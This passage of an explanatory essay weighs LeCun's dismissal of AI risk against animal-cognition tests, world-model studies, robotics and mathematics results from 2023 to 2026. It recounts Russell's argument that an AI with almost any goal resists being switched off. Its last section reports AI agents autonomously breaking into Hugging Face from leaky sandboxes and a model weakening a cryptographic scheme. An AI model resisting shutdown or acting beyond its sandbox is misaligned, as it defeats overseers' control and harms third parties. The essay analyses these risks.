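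This reading makes LeCun's position more reasonable, but also more dependent on companies behaving well. Bengio doubts that they will, and cites the fossil fuel industry and the drug thalidomide as cases where profit conflicted with public safety. LeCun told Ng that a company should withdraw a product if a small trial reveals real rather than imagined harm. A company under pressure from competitors will often be tempted to call the harm imagined.

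### Whether AI would stay obedient

LeCun's fallback argument is that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he expects AI to surpass people in every domain and still serve them, like a brilliant member of staff who doesn't want the boss's job. Russell replies that even without such a wish, a machine with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so if it is switched off. LeCun answered on Facebook that only a fool would build such a robot without safeguards. His answer assumes that somebody knows how to write safeguards that work.

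The same assumption divided the speakers at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. *Munk AI debate*, a post that shares Bengio and Tegmark's concern, reports that LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, the same range Bengio and Tegmark gave for superhuman AI. Unlike them, LeCun thought language models would play no part in it. Mitchell expected nothing dangerous in the foreseeable future. If five years is possible, waiting for a dog-like stage before starting safety work could leave very little time.

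LeCun argued in Toronto that there is no existential risk because people will solve the problem. Bengio and Tegmark answered that people have to admit there is a risk in order to solve it. The post compares this to fire in a city. An outsider can say that fire hardly ever destroys a modern city, but the fire chief, whose work is the reason, has to think about fire all the time.

The post agrees with LeCun that language models are a dead end, but still warns about AI. Its main objection is to LeCun's own design, which it predicts will produce human-level AIs that pursue their own interests with "callous disregard for humanity". LeCun has said that good people's AIs would stop bad people's AIs, but the post argues that this can't work if nobody knows how to build a powerful AI that is good.

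## What AI systems have done since 2023, set against the claim

In 2023 most of this dispute was about machines that didn't exist. Since then language models have learned to interpret images, control robots and break into computers, so researchers can now test some of the disputed claims.

### Tests of animal intelligence

LeCun described dog-level AI informally and did not propose a way to measure it. The closest measure researchers have is tests that psychologists designed for animals. Animal-AI, released in 2019, adapts such tests for machines. A program steers a ball around a simulated three-dimensional arena, collecting green and yellow balls that represent food and avoiding red ones. The 900 tasks range from reaching visible food to remembering food that has moved behind a wall and using objects as tools.

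Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave 40 of these tasks to three leading models of the time (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro). In an earlier study, 59 children aged six to ten had done the same 40 tasks. After each picture of the arena, the models wrote a short script of turns and forward movements. They often succeeded on the easiest tasks and hardly ever on the hardest, and the children did better overall. But the models received no pictures while they were moving, so they could turn past a target without detecting it. They were also limited to 30 scripts per task. The low scores therefore partly reflect clumsy controls, and all three models are now long out of date.

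Newer models have done much better on tests designed for rats and mice. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine of these tests into small maps made of text characters. The models weren't told the goal and had to work it out from rewards, as an animal would. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time on average, compared with roughly 78.9% for rodents and 38% for random moves. In one maze, an animal has to collect food from four of eight arms and remember which ones it has already emptied. Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, compared with about 70% for rodents.

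The comparison favors the model, and its rodent figures are estimates that Bugaud made from published experiments with different measures of success. Each model's score comes from whichever of three map formats it did best with. With only the overhead view, scores fall by 5 to 15 points, which could put Opus 4.7 below the rodents. In the water maze, a mouse has to remember where a hidden platform is, but the text version shows the platform on the map. When the task was learning to leave a compartment before a shock, most of the leading models succeeded 10% to 40% of the time, compared with about 70% for rats.

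CheeseBench is still evidence against LeCun's 2024 view that language models have only a very primitive form of memory and planning. But it does not test what he considers hardest, making sense of a continuous stream of sights and sounds, which mice do well. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (2026) describes a competition in which artificial agents did a visual navigation task that mice had also done. One large network learned the task well, but its performance dropped by 35% under changes such as fog and different lighting, which mice cope with after little exposure.

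That network wasn't a language model, but Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, found a similar weakness in four leading language models controlling a simulated robot. When the camera images were noisy, partly blocked or missing, the models' scores fell by 20 to 77 points out of 100. None of these tests included dogs, so they can't settle whether AI has reached dog level. They suggest AI has caught up with small animals on some puzzles but is still behind them in coping with a changing scene.

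### World models inside language models

LeCun told Lex Fridman that learning to predict words most probably wouldn't produce a world model. The first well-known evidence against this came from the board game Othello. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported training a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, only on lists of Othello moves. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

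*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. One model, trained on shortest routes, found the true shortest route for 97% of journeys it hadn't seen. But when the researchers reconstructed street maps from the models' routes, the maps included streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

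The shortest-route model was also fragile. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, 66% of its routes were still valid. When they replaced 10%, only 6% were. A model trained on random wandering was much more robust, with 51% of its routes valid even when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns. General-purpose language models were also inconsistent. GPT-4 solved all the seating puzzles it was given, yet it often gave conflicting answers about what could follow from two sets of clues that meant the same thing.

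These results seemed to support LeCun, but in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the model trained on random wandering. They could reliably identify 99.6% of intersections from its internal activity. When they activated the model's representation of an intersection and specified a turn, the representation of the correct next intersection usually responded most strongly. They could also make the model behave as if the taxi were somewhere else. The model also represented the direction of the destination.

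Most of the model's illegal turns happened because it failed to track the taxi's position. This was most likely on long journeys, which were rare in its training data. When the researchers strengthened its internal signal for the taxi's position, illegal turns became much less likely. The model therefore had a good map but sometimes misplaced the taxi on it. A passenger would experience the same wrong turns whatever their cause, so Vafa and colleagues were right that such a model can be unreliable, but wrong to infer from its mistakes that it had no coherent map.

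*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a transformer formed a more consistent map from the same kind of taxi data when it also learned to predict its own next internal state. This method resembles JEPA, which predicts abstract summaries, so LeCun may be right that predicting summaries is a better way to learn a world model, even though predicting the next token can also produce one.

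With its few thousand intersections and fixed rules, Manhattan is far simpler than a dog's world. ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test, in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar small games without instructions. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the test's organisers, who reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, or 99% with different software connecting it to the games. Astra kept compact notes on the state of each game and what each control did.

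Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called this a symbolic world model and said nobody knew how robust the ability was. It is quite different from LeCun's proposal, because Astra writes its model in symbols, whereas JEPA learns abstract summaries from video. These studies count against LeCun's claim that language models can't form world models, but they don't show that language models understand physical objects as well as an animal does.

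### Mathematics and housework

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than in housework. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how well computers can find approximate solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026) reports that by September models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most forecasters, had expected 32% by the end of the year.

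At an event in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that today's AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, on the Korean news site iNews24). This is a large exception, because Bengio's fear of rapid progress is about AI systems that do AI research, which consists largely of mathematics and programming.

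On 4 July 2026, LeCun posted, in reply to the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, that no robot is nearly as smart as a house cat. Two months later OpenAI released Astra, and robots improved noticeably. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm, gave it paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, the painting was remarkably good.

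Huang and colleagues measured such abilities in simulation. Their scores, shown below, give partial credit for completed steps. Paimon, a specialised robot program, had the highest overall score on the same test.

| System | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4% | 78.3% | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6% | 82.5% | 46.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5% | 77.7% | 40.0% |
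| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9% | 69.4% | 38.8% |
| Paimon | 89.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% |

The language models' plans were mostly right, but the models often failed to carry them out. All four scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grip the rim. None scored above 20% at clearing a desk. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the handling failures to a limited understanding of how objects can be held and used, which is close to what LeCun says is missing.

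*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested Astra on eight real robots, without demonstrations or special training. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in two of four trials on one robot arm, succeeded in 9 of 23 attempts to find its way around and search for things, and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. When it couldn't see the mouth of a vase, it moved its free arm to get a view from the camera on that wrist. With one pair of robotic hands, it failed all three attempts to grasp anything, then succeeded in all three after people wrote grasping movements for it.

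Astra is also slow. On a humanoid robot, it spent about 90% of each run thinking, and a single trial of picking something up and dropping it took over an hour. This problem doesn't show up in most simulators, because the simulated world stops while the model thinks. The researchers therefore built a simulated flat where time keeps passing. Astra left the refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to a table. It kept pushing a tap handle that it needed to turn, and the sink overflowed. It correctly decided to turn off the heat once an egg had set, but did so about 90 seconds too late, and the egg charred. These few examples don't give a failure rate, but they support LeCun's view of robots, because a cat has to act while things around it keep moving.

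Self-driving cars show that AI can master at least one demanding physical skill. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. However, developing them took many millions of miles of driving, while the 17-year-old in LeCun's example learns to drive in about 20 hours. The teenager can also use the same understanding of the world to park a bicycle or carry a sofa downstairs, which a driverless car can't do.

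AI has therefore outdone people at some of the hardest intellectual work while remaining worse than a cat at getting around a house. This counts against any general rule that animal-level skills must come first. But LeCun's claim is about superintelligence, and success in mathematics doesn't prove that AI can reach it without an animal's abilities. AI can practise mathematics with reliable feedback, and long projects without such feedback may still need the kind of understanding LeCun describes.

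There are also signs that dog-like skills might emerge from systems that are already superhuman at mathematics, the reverse of the order LeCun expects. On RoboDojo, a simulated test of robot skills, Astra succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 6.9% for a specialised robot program trained for that test. When Astra studied demonstrations and corrected the other program's proposed movements, the two together succeeded 54.2% of the time. But Astra works with images as well as text, so its success doesn't refute LeCun's view that text alone carries too little information.

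### Hacking and rogue agents

An AI can attack a computer without physical skills such as gripping a bowl. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and judged the model to be about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but found that its practical advantage at discovering them was unclear.

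In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a way to effectively halve the key strength of HAWK. HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and experts had spent two years looking for weaknesses in it. The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

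Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack harmed no one and probably prevented some harm. But a criminal or a hostile government could use a similar model against a system that people rely on. This supports the AI-risk proponents' view that an AI can be dangerous without a dog's grasp of the physical world. However, it is evidence about people deliberately using AI to do harm, not about whether an AI might escape human control.

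The July attack on Hugging Face is closer to a loss of control, because OpenAI's agents carried it out autonomously. LeCun told Forlini in October that he had "zero concerns" about the recent run of such incidents and wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and blamed the labs for leaky sandboxes and a poor understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher also criticised the labs' security that week but was much more worried than LeCun, calling it one of the main reasons AI may do great harm.

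If LeCun is right about the cause, the attack is not evidence that AI systems want power. But Russell's warning about machines with the wrong objective doesn't require them to want power. Agents that do "exactly what they've been asked to do" by breaking into another company's computers fit his warning well.

In Seoul, LeCun said that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and that with proper safety standards, developing it would be safer than building a jet. He also repeated that there will be no sudden leap. Astra's failures in the simulated flat give some support to the first point, since an AI that floods a kitchen could not run power stations without people. They are much less reassuring about the damage AI could do through computers.

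Better sandboxes would help, as LeCun suggests, but they may become harder to build, because sandboxes are software and models are getting better at exploiting software flaws. His explanation is also hard to reconcile with his advice to wait. If labs can't reliably contain today's agents, they have safety work to do before anyone builds dog-level AI. LeCun could reply that this work is ordinary computer security and has little to do with superintelligence. That would be fair if the methods for containing today's agents turn out to be useless for more capable ones, but nobody has shown that they will.
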